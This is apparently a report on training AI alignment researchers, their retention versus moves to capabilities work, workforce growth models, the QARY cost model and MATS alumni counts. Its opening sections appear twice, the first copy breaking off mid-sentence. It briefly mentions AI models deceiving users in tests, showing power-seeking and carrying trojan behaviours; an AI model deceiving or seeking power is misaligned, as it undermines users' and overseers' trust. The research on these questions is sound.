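# Trained alignment researchers as a lasting asset, and their loss to capabilities work

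## What counts as a trained alignment researcher, and as leaving

Alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also includes policy, governance and security. Charitable funders pay to train newcomers in alignment research, mostly through short research programmes. The systems those newcomers study soon go out of date, so the lasting result of the funding is the people it trained. Their value over time depends on how much of their experience applies to later systems and on whether they keep working on safety. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models, want many of the same skills for other purposes.

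Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main aim is to make AI systems more capable. The plainest example is pretraining, in which engineers train a network to predict the next word across a vast body of text. A larger network trained on more text is generally more capable. In an alignment experiment, by contrast, researchers might set up a situation in which a model could reach its goal by deceiving the user, and then watch what it does. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training programme MATS, likened such tests to leaving cookies near a child and only pretending to look away.

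Kidd also argued in that interview that "all safety work is capabilities work", giving reinforcement learning from human feedback as his main example. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and engineers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues developed it as safety work, to steer models towards what people want. It also turned raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions, which helped start the commercial rush that followed ChatGPT. Kidd was 50–50 on whether the method sped up capabilities needlessly, since he thought somebody else would soon have found it.

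Jobs can also be hard to classify. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* reports that Amodei and other safety researchers at OpenAI trained a series of ever larger language models, up to one with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Another of Amodei's teams worked out "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the inputs of its training. Someone on such a team who splits the week between alignment and pretraining fits neither category well. The most usable test is the job's main aim, regardless of its title or the person's motives. Under that test, someone who takes a pretraining job hoping to make models safer has moved to capabilities work, though a funder who knows her may reasonably disagree.

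### From course to fellowship to job

According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, people usually enter the field by taking machine learning classes, reading a lot and then doing a research fellowship. People aiming for policy work study economics or political science, volunteer on campaigns and apply to policy fellowships. Many begin with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, which runs such courses with a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs.

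A fellowship is a months-long programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The best-known example is MATS, which began in December 2021 and grew out of a part-time project by Stanford students. Applicants for its winter 2027 cohort first write short answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to do experimental work may then have to take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the mentors' research streams, and MATS uses both rankings to match them.

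Fellows work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet a research manager weekly. They usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. The stipend is $19,200, up from $15,000 for the summer 2026 cohort, and MATS also covers housing, meals, travel and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing. About four in five fellows who apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research get it. A graduate may therefore have had from three months to well over a year of supervised work.

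The programme is growing fast. MATS gave a total of 446 fellows when it advertised the summer 2026 cohort, and by August 2026 it counted 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. It has also moved from two cohorts a year to three|

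## What counts as a trained alignment researcher, and as leaving

Alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes policy, governance and security. Charitable funders pay to train newcomers in alignment research, mostly through short research programmes. The systems they study soon go out of date, so the lasting result of this funding is the people it trains. Their long-term value depends on how much of their experience applies to later systems and on whether they keep working on safety. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models, want many of the same skills for other purposes.

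Capabilities work is research or engineering aimed mainly at making AI systems more able. Pretraining is the plainest example. Engineers train a network to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and a larger network trained on more text is generally more able. Alignment researchers might instead set up a situation in which a model could reach its goal by deceiving the user, then watch what it does. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training programme MATS, likened such tests to leaving cookies near a child and only pretending to look away.

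Kidd also argued in that interview that "all safety work is capabilities work", and his main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and engineers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues developed it as safety work, to steer models towards what people want. It also turned raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions, which helped start the commercial rush that followed ChatGPT. Kidd was 50–50 on whether the method sped up capabilities needlessly, because he thought somebody else would soon have found it.

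Jobs can also be hard to classify. At OpenAI, Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of increasingly large language models, up to one with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), according to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*. Another of Amodei's teams had begun to develop what became "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the inputs of its training. Someone who splits the week between alignment and pretraining fits neither category well. The most usable test is the main aim of the job, regardless of its title or the person's motives. Under that test, someone who takes a pretraining job hoping to make models safer has moved to capabilities work, though a funder who knows her may reasonably disagree.

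### From course to fellowship to job

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that people usually enter alignment research by taking machine learning classes, reading widely and then doing a research fellowship. People aiming for policy work study economics or political science, volunteer on campaigns and apply to policy fellowships. Many begin with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, which runs these courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs.

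A fellowship is a programme lasting several months that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. MATS, a prominent example, began in late 2021 as a part-time project by Stanford students. Applicants for its winter 2027 cohort first write short answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to do experimental work may then have to take a coding test lasting three to five hours. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the mentors' research streams, and MATS uses both rankings to match them.

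Fellows work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, normally in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet a research manager weekly. They usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. The stipend is $19,200, and MATS also provides housing, meals, travel and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing. About four in five fellows who apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research get it. A graduate may therefore have had from three months to well over a year of supervised work.

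MATS is growing fast. It reported a total of 446 fellows when it advertised its summer 2026 cohort, which offered a $15,000 stipend. By August 2026 it counted 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors, and that autumn it moved to three cohorts a year. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 graduates now work in AI safety or security.

The field has no licence or standard degree, so a completed fellowship is the nearest thing to a qualification. Employers treat it with some caution. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and some said that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. They said the strongest evidence about a candidate was having worked with the person, or a recommendation from a colleague they trusted.

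### Size and growth of the field

The most recent detailed public estimate, from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (September 2025), is that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The technical staff worked at 67 active organisations. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. A curve fitted to the data showed technical staff growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. If the technical trend held, the 600 would have become about 730 by September 2026.

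These numbers are rough. The author based them on each organisation's team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and called the result an intuitive guess. The count mostly leaves out staff who work on safety only part of the time. The estimate for Google DeepMind was 30, but one reader thought the true figure was above 40. Another reader noticed that each new edition had raised the figures for past years, and estimated from the size of those revisions that the current total might be 50–100% too low.

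The 21% growth rate is probably too low, because the model gives each organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding and so misses the growth of existing teams. A doubling from 300 to 600 in three years works out at 26% a year, though part of that rise comes from better coverage. Capabilities staff may be growing faster still. A commenter estimated 30–40% a year, based partly on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, but company totals are a loose guide because they include sales and support staff.

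In spring 2026 MATS paid a contractor for a fuller count, listing every AI safety organisation with its headcount and spending. The contractor wrote in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) that they expected MATS to publish the results later that year. The notes show some of the difficulties in counting. One funder appeared in a senior position at four organisations. An incubator for young researchers gave perhaps 10–25% of its effort to AI risk, so it is unclear how many of its staff to include.

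BlueDot counts nearly 1,000 former students in full-time safety jobs, which would be most of the 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate, so the two counts probably define the field differently. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field, that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026. Technical posts, starting from a base of 600 and growing by 21% a year, increase by only about 125 a year. Some fellows will attend more than one programme or go back to a degree, and some existing posts will fall vacant. Still, unless the headcount is badly low, many trained people will end up elsewhere because the field had no post for them, and someone counting later could easily mistake them for people hired away by another employer.

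### Durable and compounding

An asset is durable if it keeps its value over time. Trained researchers do so if they stay in safety work and their experience remains useful. The retention rate is the share of a group in safety work at a stated time after training. Carry-over is the share of a researcher's usefulness that remains after the systems or methods studied change. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group's original value that remains. In a hypothetical group where 10% of those in safety work leave each year (the annual exit rate), 59 of every 100 remain after five years. If a change of methods has also halved each person's usefulness, the group retains about 30% of its original value, a much larger loss than the retention rate alone would suggest.

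Most published figures come from snapshot counts, which record where alumni work on one date but not when they moved. A researcher who spent two years on capabilities and then returned to alignment is counted the same as one who never left.

An asset compounds if it produces more of itself. A researcher does this by mentoring newcomers, some of whom stay and mentor others in turn. A theorist who works alone on one problem for twenty years is durable but does not compound. An organiser who brings thirty students into the field and then leaves is not durable, but she compounds if those students go on to recruit others. Training programmes do not reliably produce people who both stay in the field and bring others into it. Kairos runs a fellowship to help people build AI safety groups at universities, and 80,000 Hours notes that most participants so far have gone on to pursue research roles.

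MATS used "durable capacity" to mean people who work with growing independence and eventually mentor others. Its interviews suggest why these two qualities should be considered separately. Technical organisations told MATS that they had money and promising juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, and that quality falls when one senior researcher supervises too many. New graduates need mentoring before they can mentor others. If most leave before they become senior, recruitment can keep the field growing without increasing its capacity to train people.

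### Six destinations

| Destination | What belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work outside frontier AI companies | Research at nonprofits, universities and independent groups | Redwood Research |
| Safety work inside frontier AI companies | Jobs whose main aim is to reduce risks from the company's systems | Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team |
| Capabilities work | Jobs whose main aim is to make AI more able, at any employer | Pretraining |
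| A startup | A young company, whether or not its product concerns safety | Elicit |
| Government or policy | Public bodies, think tanks and advocacy | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| Outside AI | Any other occupation | A return to an earlier profession |

A move to capabilities work or out of AI counts as leaving. A move into government usually keeps a person in AI safety, though it may end their technical research. Startups need a second label for the kind of work they do, because that work varies widely. MATS lists Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, among the "AI safety startups" its alumni founded, and it would be odd to count Apollo's founders as having left.

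Elicit is harder to classify. Its parent, Ought, was a nonprofit that did alignment research. In September 2023, Ought spun Elicit off as an independent company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff there. Elicit later raised $22 million at a $100 million valuation. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, the contractor first wondered how donors felt about having paid for the research behind a business. Austin Chen, a friend of Elicit's founders, replied that they were probably pleased, because Ought had received about $8 million for its shares to spend on its charitable mission and Elicit's product helps researchers do better science. Whether the transferred staff left alignment research depends on the work they now do, not on the company's legal form.

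Resigning from an AI company doesn't by itself mean that a researcher has left safety work. Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he had left Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*), but whether he also left safety work depends on what job he takes next.

### Whether a safety job at a frontier AI company counts as staying

People in the field disagree about this, and the answer changes every retention figure.

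Those who would count such jobs argue that some safety work is easier, or only possible, inside the companies. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some topics benefit from access to the newest models, including how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one. MATS describes "implementation" roles, in which engineers build a safety measure into a product without making the model worse at coding, factual accuracy or following instructions, and it concluded that nobody outside the companies can study this. Companies tend to fill these roles from their own engineering staff, so fellowship graduates more often compete for research posts. Kidd also argued that a company can influence its rivals by making a model that is safer and nearly as capable as the best on the market, because this shows that such a product is possible and regulators can then hold the rivals to the same standard.

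The opposing view starts from what the companies do as a whole. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen objected to 80,000 Hours listing posts at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. Ellen argued that OpenAI's drive for scale had led Google and others to copy it, and that safety advisers should not support such organisations by default. Some of the posts, Ellen added, looked more like lobbying or engineering support. Asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety, Ellen answered that it depends on what "work on safety" means, since designers in established industries begin by limiting what a machine is used for, where, and by whom.

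The access argument is good for some topics but weak for others. Kidd himself said that researchers outside the companies keep producing excellent interpretability work (the study of what happens inside a model) on openly available models a step behind the best. Ellen's complaint about job labels is easy to answer, because a lobbying post fails the main-aim test. The complaint about the race is harder to answer, because it applies even to an excellent researcher who works only on alignment. The two camps disagree about whether a safety team does more to reduce the risk from its company's models than to help the company build and sell them faster. Both can find support in the history of human feedback.

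Nobody outside the companies knows how many people are in question. For a March 2026 column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson asked the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai to search public profiles and company pages. It found 373 safety staff, about 3% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and 119 of the safety staff were at Anthropic. The count was broad, and included temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low but gave no others. Anthropic added that safety runs through all its key teams and is "not siloed into one function". That may well be true, but counting this way would let a company class many ordinary engineering jobs as safety work.

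It makes sense to record safety jobs inside and outside the companies separately, and to give the retention rate with and without the company jobs. If 50 of 100 graduates worked on safety outside the companies and 25 inside them, the rate would be 75% with the company jobs and 50% without them. A reader who saw only one figure could not tell whether it included those jobs.

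## Models of how a body of researchers grows, ages and shrinks

A retention rate describes one group of graduates. To work out what departures do to the whole field, one also has to count the people who join. The simplest model is one line long:

next year's researchers = this year's researchers × (1 − annual exit rate) + entrants

Suppose 600 people do technical safety work, 8.5% of them leave within a year, and 100 newcomers arrive. The next year's total is 600 × 0.915 + 100, or 649. Later totals depend on why the newcomers came.

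If the number of entrants is fixed, perhaps because a funder pays for the same number of places every year, growth slows over time. The field gains 49 people in the first year, but each year's gain is smaller than the last because 8.5% of a larger field is more people leaving. Growth stops when leavers equal entrants, at 100 ÷ 0.085, or about 1,180 people. If entrants instead come in proportion to the people already there, because existing researchers recruit and train them, growth compounds at a constant annual rate equal to the entry rate minus the exit rate.

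Existing researchers bring some newcomers into a field, and others arrive from outside. Growth compounds only if existing researchers bring in newcomers faster than people leave. If every 100 researchers bring in five newcomers a year while 8.5 leave, a field that also gains 100 entrants a year from outside levels off at about 2,860 people.

Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, review models of how technologies spread, which divide in a similar way. "Broadcasting" models cover people who hear of a technology through mass media, as when someone joins the field after reading a news story about AI risk. "Word-of-mouth" models cover people who learn of it from someone they know, such as a mentor. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) considers an outside source of recruits, IT consulting firms, some of which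 employ hundreds of thousands of people. Hiring from them would enlarge the field without relying on current researchers to recruit, though somebody would still have to supervise the new staff.

Computer science seems to have come to rely less on outside entrants and more on newcomers its own members recruit. In *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem*, Wu, Venkatramanan and Chiu (2015) checked the publication records of 1.3 million authors to see whether each newcomer had an established co-author in their first year. The share without one fell from 91% in 1960 to about 22% in 2009. They concluded that the field's own members account for much of its exponential growth. However, a shared paper is weak evidence of recruitment, since some newcomers would have entered anyway and then found a senior colleague to write with.

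### Turning a snapshot into an annual exit rate

The equation needs an annual exit rate, but training programmes mostly publish counts taken at a single date. If a share R of graduates remains t years after training, and the same fraction of those remaining leaves each year, the annual exit rate is 1 − R^(1/t). If 80% of graduates remain, a little above the 75% that MATS gives for its pre-2026 graduates, and they finished training an average of 2.5 years before the count, the exit rate is 1 − 0.8^(1/2.5), or about 8.5% a year.

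The 2.5-year average is an assumption, and the exit rate depends heavily on it. With an average of 1.5 years the exit rate would be 13.8%, and with four years it would be 5.4%. A programme that is growing fast has mostly recent graduates, so its average may well be short. Using an average also slightly underestimates the rate. If half the graduates finished six months ago and half finished four and a half years ago, the average is still 2.5 years, but the exit rate would have to be 9.2% for 80% of them to remain in the field.

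A more serious problem is that people may not leave at a constant rate. Wu and colleagues found that about 53% of newcomers to computer science never published again after their first year. About 5% of the rest left each year, at every career stage. At those rates, 42% of a cohort remains after three years and about 30% after ten. Fitting a constant exit rate to the three-year figure alone would give 25% a year and predict that only 6% remain after ten years.

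Wu and colleagues point out that some of those one-time authors were probably engineers or researchers from other disciplines who never meant to stay. Similarly, some fellowship graduates may never enter the field. If a fifth of graduates never take a safety job and almost nobody leaves afterwards, a snapshot will show 80% retention even though the exit rate among working researchers is close to zero. Projecting losses of 8.5% a year would then be far too pessimistic. A programme could find out by counting how many of the same cohort work in safety at two points, say one year and five years after it finished.

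Judging by comparable professions, 8.5% would be unremarkable. *Reproducing scientists' mobility* (2018) counts scientists as having left academia when they publish nothing for two years in a row, and finds that a constant exit rate of about 10% a year fits the data well. *Survival Analysis of Faculty Retention and Promotion in the Social Sciences* followed 1,332 university teachers and found that half had left by their ninth year, equivalent to 7.4% a year. The first quarter left within five years and the second within the next four, so departures sped up around the time American universities usually decide on tenure. People in both studies could leave academia or a faculty post and keep doing research elsewhere, so these rates may overstate the loss of researchers.

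### The effect of doubling the exit rate

Suppose the field grows by 25% a year, about its estimated pace from 2022 to 2025. If 8.5% of researchers leave each year, entrants must equal 33.5% of the current total. A field of 600 would then need 201 newcomers in a year, 51 of them to replace leavers. If the exit rate doubled to 17% and the entry rate stayed the same, growth would fall to 16.5% a year, and the field would take 4.5 years to double in size instead of 3.1.

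Starting from 600 people, the totals after ten years are:

| Entrants each year | 8.5% leave each year | 17% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 33.5% of current researchers | 5,590 | 2,760 |
| A fixed 201 people | 1,640 | 1,090 |

If entry is fixed, doubling the exit rate leaves the field a third smaller after ten years than it would otherwise be. If entry is proportional to the field's size, the field is half as large, because it also loses everyone the leavers would have recruited. This assumes that all researchers recruit equally well, which is unlikely. Wu and colleagues found that computer science authors became more likely to publish with newcomers over roughly their first ten years. The departure of a junior researcher may therefore reduce recruitment only slightly at first, though the field also loses someone who might have become a senior mentor.

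No field can grow by 25% a year forever. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) models a research topic in which scientists attract others at first but gradually use up its opportunities, such as possible discoveries, grants and citations, so the number of people working on it rises quickly and later declines. Scientists who leave an exhausted topic may still stay in science, so a count of people in one branch of alignment, such as interpretability, could show heavy losses even if alignment as a whole lost nobody.

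The number of paid posts can also limit growth. *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* models professors as filling a limited number of positions, which open up when someone leaves or when universities add capacity. In a field with a fixed 600 posts and a long queue of applicants, doubling the annual exit rate from 8.5% to 17% would leave the headcount at 600 but reduce the share of people with at least five years' experience from 64% to 39%.

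American engineering has for years had more PhDs seeking faculty posts than posts to fill. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* calculates an "academic reproductive number" for each discipline, where a value of 10 means that someone with a PhD has roughly a one-in-ten chance of a faculty post. The average from 2006 to 2021 was 3.7 in civil and environmental engineering, 12.1 in biomedical engineering and 14.8 in nuclear engineering. At values like these, training more people mainly adds to the number waiting for a post.

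Alignment may be partly in this position, since programmes train far more fellows each year than there are new technical posts. If the number of posts limits the field, a junior who leaves is fairly easy to replace, and the harm from attrition is lost experience. Experience is already scarce in any field that grows quickly. With 25% annual growth and an 8.5% annual exit rate, only 21% of researchers would have been there five years earlier. MATS found a shortage of senior supervisors, so the seniority of those who leave matters more than the average exit rate.

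### The QARY model

The stock equation counts every researcher equally. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a model that instead estimates how much useful research each person will do, to compare training programmes by their cost. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability who is still in the AI profession, working at peak productivity on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

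*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the formula for each participant over a period of 60 years:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

Research labour is the time a person spends on research, with 2,000 hours counted as a full year. Scientist-equivalence adjusts for the type of job, counting a scientist as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1. Since some PhD students later become scientists or professors, their expected value after graduation rises to about 0.67. Ability compares the person with the average machine learning researcher, so someone twice as good has a weight of 2.

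Relevance compares the topic with adversarial robustness. The Center gave a weight of 10 to research on trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) and 0 to some other topics. Productivity compares the person's current output with their peak output, and is about 0.5 for a student halfway through a PhD. The time discount reduces the value of later research. The last weight is the probability that the person is still in AI, which declines along an S-shaped curve over the 60 years.

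A programme's benefit is the difference between what participants do with it and what they would have done without it. In a simplified example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years and could then work for 58 years. Without the programme they would choose topics with a relevance of 0, and with it they choose adversarial robustness. If every other weight is 1, each student produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs on average. The programme therefore produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

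The weight for staying measures whether a graduate remains in the AI profession, so it does not distinguish safety from capabilities work and does not change if she leaves alignment for pretraining. The move could instead lower her relevance weight, and the modellers assume that some students drift to less relevant topics after a PhD. But the lowest relevance in their examples is 0, so capabilities work can cancel the benefit of her later years but cannot count as harm. Replacing the staying weight with a retention rate for safety work would count the loss twice if the same departure also lowered relevance.

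The formula also covers only the research that participants do themselves. It has no separate term for people they later recruit, although the high weight for professors may partly reflect their students. The model can therefore represent trained researchers as a lasting asset, but it can't directly represent the compounding growth that comes from recruitment.

### The research discount rate

The research discount rate is how much less a year of research is worth if it begins a year later. The Center used 20%, so research beginning next year is worth 80% as much as research beginning today, and research beginning in two years is worth 64% as much. At that rate, a year of research now is worth as much as six years of research beginning eight years from now, which is about when a young undergraduate might finish a PhD.

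The modellers' main reason was that new topics in machine learning often grow exponentially. A fourth researcher can influence a topic's direction far more than a 301st can. The modellers guessed that mechanistic interpretability would have had 20% more researchers by 2023 if it had begun a year earlier, though they thought 30% was also plausible. They also thought that anyone who expects very powerful AI soon should discount later work more heavily.

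New topics keep appearing, which weakens the growth argument. That argument shows the value of joining a topic early, but someone trained today could be among the first three people on a topic that begins in 2030. A 20% rate still suits a funder who values each researcher by her share of the field's total effort, because that share falls by 20% a year in a field growing by 25% a year. The point about powerful AI arriving soon is more direct, since research finished after the dangerous systems are in use may be too late to help.

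Other people think later research is worth more, because the most useful safety work may need AI models and concepts that do not exist yet. If research gained 20% in value each year, a year's work today would be worth 23% as much as a year's work done eight years later. The modellers accepted that better AI models would make some research more relevant, but argued that the language models of 2023 already showed forms of deception and power-seeking worth studying.

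*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how governments might verify limits on AI development, can represent both views. Its equations let the yield of safety research change with the capability of AI systems. But the calibration holds the yield constant, so a year of research at the normal level of effort always adds 1.03 units of knowledge. Each such year reduces the risk of catastrophe at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Even at a constant yield, early research has an advantage because it lowers the risk for longer.

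The choice of discount rate largely determines how much attrition matters. The table below gives the value of ten years' work, in years of research done now, counting each year from its start:

| Value of research begun a year later | No exits | 8.5% leave each year | 17% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| The same | 10 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 20% more | 26.0 | 15.8 | 9.8 |

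At the Center's rate, doubling exits from 8.5% to 17% reduces the value of the decade by 18%. Starting the same decade one year later reduces it by 20%, and starting three years later reduces it by almost half. A funder who accepts this rate should care at least as much about how soon trainees begin useful research as about how long they stay, and should hesitate to send them through a five-year PhD first. If later research is worth 20% more, doubling exits reduces the decade's value by 38%, and starting later increases it.

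The 20% discount rate also gives little value to work done far in the future. Even an endless career with no risk of leaving would be worth only five years of present research. If 8.5% of researchers leave each year, the first ten years provide 96% of the discounted value of a person's career. Defending training on the ground that graduates will still be useful in 20 years requires a much lower discount rate.

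In a discussion of AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, one commenter assumed that each new researcher would cost $30,000 and produce ten QARYs after discounting, which gave 333 QARYs per million dollars. Another replied that ten was impossible at a 20% discount rate, and that engineers should count for much less than scientists. The first commenter cut the estimate to about 75 QARYs per million dollars, and noted that a three-year delay before participants entered the field would halve that.

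### Results for students and professionals

The Center applied the model to four programmes for students and three for professionals. It also estimated the value of paying an exceptional scientist for a year, or an exceptional PhD student for five years, to study trojans.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
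| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a research prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
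| Paying a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The professional programmes did better mainly because they cost little per person, about $15 at the social compared with $500,000 for the scientist. Socials are hard to expand, so the modellers did not conclude that a funder should pay only for them. Atlas did badly partly because it spent a lot on each participant. The model also did not count anything Atlas achieved outside technical safety research, and the modellers had not been able to check their assumptions with Atlas's main organisers.

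Weighting for productivity, staying in AI and time reduced the estimates for stipends and MLSS about 50-fold, for Atlas about 70-fold and for the student group about 20-fold. The student group's estimate fell less because some of its members were already PhD students and would begin research sooner. The estimates for the professional programmes fell only about 14-fold. The published results add all three weights in one step, so they do not show how much of the reduction comes from people leaving AI. The modellers attributed much of the reduction to the time discount.

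Changing the discount rate can reverse the ranking of student and professional programmes, because students do most of their research years later. If later research is worth enough more than earlier research, undergraduate stipends rank above every other programme, including the social. The ranking in the table uses a 20% discount rate, so for anyone who rejects that rate, it is poor evidence against training young people.

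Several readers questioned the inputs. One did not understand how paying one scientist for a year could produce 84 years of research, and wondered whether the figure included other people the scientist might mentor. The reply was that the scientist had ten times the average ability and worked on a topic with ten times the standard relevance, which gives 100, and that small reductions for time and productivity lowered this to 84. Another reader then found that every ability setting in the code was equal to 1, and asked where the tenfold ability came from.

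The estimate for the social drew a more damaging objection. A reader who worked through the code found that, in the model, attending raised the average relevance of a person's research by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257, and gave each attendee roughly half a QARY, which is a lot to expect from one evening. The reader also noticed that the code appeared to divide the total gain by 400 attendees, although average attendance was set at about 312.

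When asked where such figures came from, the modellers said they had asked programme organisers which topics participants worked on before and after, then applied the Center's own judgement of each topic's relevance. They called this far from perfect and said they would prefer to survey participants directly. They also argued that the rankings did not depend much on these guesses, because the assumed effects on relevance differed only about twofold between professional programmes, while the cost per participant differed about twentyfold. The reader was not persuaded, because the twofold difference was itself a guess. If the workshop had changed a hundred times as many people's research as the social, the order would have reversed. The modellers' own tests support this objection, because a programme's estimated benefit could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics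 matter, far more than it would change under any exit rate considered here.

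## Alumni counts: how many fellowship graduates stayed in safety work

About four in five fellowship graduates are usually estimated to work in AI safety. Individual counts range from 61% to about 95%, depending on which graduates were reached, how recently they had finished and which jobs counted as safety work. The fellowships produced most of these figures themselves, and nearly all the figures show where graduates worked at a single point in time.

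### Counts by MATS

In its autumn 2025 call for applications, MATS said that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It did not explain how it counted them. The employers it listed include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the 80% includes people in safety jobs at frontier AI companies. MATS did not say what share of alumni hold those jobs.

MATS has not always repeated the condition about graduation dates. Eric Dhan of MATS kept it in a mailing about the summer 2026 programme, but a MATS advertisement for the same programme omitted it and said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in safety or security. That wording includes people who had graduated only months earlier.

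MATS's current figure for pre-2026 graduates is 75%, down from 80%, but the drop does not prove that anyone left safety work, because the newer figure also includes 2025 graduates. If they made up half the group, rates of 80% among older graduates and 70% among 2025 graduates would average 75%. Departures among older graduates or a stricter count could also explain the drop.

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and received 72 answers, from 46% of the people it asked. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control (research on keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The independent researchers could include both people with a year's grant and people living on savings between job applications.

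A smaller follow-up gives a better idea of what happens just after a fellowship. From April to July 2024, 36 fellows stayed on for an extension of the main programme. MATS had chosen them from 50 applicants by looking at their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had secured outside funding, so they were probably stronger than the average graduate. About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of them:

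- 11 people (61%) were working full-time on AI safety.
- Four (22%) were doing some safety-related work.
- Three (17%) had no paid position.

MATS also wrote in its account of the extension that only 17% of people were not working on AI safety. MATS reached that figure by counting the four people with some safety-related work as having stayed, which raises the share who stayed from 61% to 83%. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were studying for PhDs. Most of the fellows had hoped for a job at a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them getting one.

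The highest figure comes from a survey in the third quarter of 2025. Of the 123 people who answered, MATS analysed the 106 whose most recent cohort was the fourth or later. The share who said they worked at an AI safety organisation ranged from 83% to 100% across cohorts and averaged about 95%. This result is hard to trust, partly because the written summary of the same data gives the share as "50–80%+". The data also show 94% of one group at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier AI company, so either the categories overlap heavily or somebody coded the answers wrongly. MATS warned that people who answer such surveys tend to be more engaged and successful, and in an overview of its selection process MATS (2026) advised treating the results as an upper bound.

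### Counts by other people

Christopher Clay made the broadest count in the summer of 2025, compiling 647 profiles of people who had done at least one of nine fellowships. The largest groups came from MATS (218), the GovAI fellowship in AI governance (118) and the ERA fellowship (84). The other six fellowships were Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS. Clay estimated that 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

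Clay used AI tools to extract the data and decided by eye, without a formal definition, whether each person's job was safety work. He called the results directional. His sample included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, who he thought made up between a third and a half of all alumni. Some were still in a fellowship when he compiled the data. The agreement with MATS's 80% is only partly reassuring, since MATS alumni made up about a third of his sample. One reader who asked about his definition was surprised that the share was so high, and Clay agreed that it would be surprising if the other fellowships all kept as large a share of their alumni in safety work as MATS.

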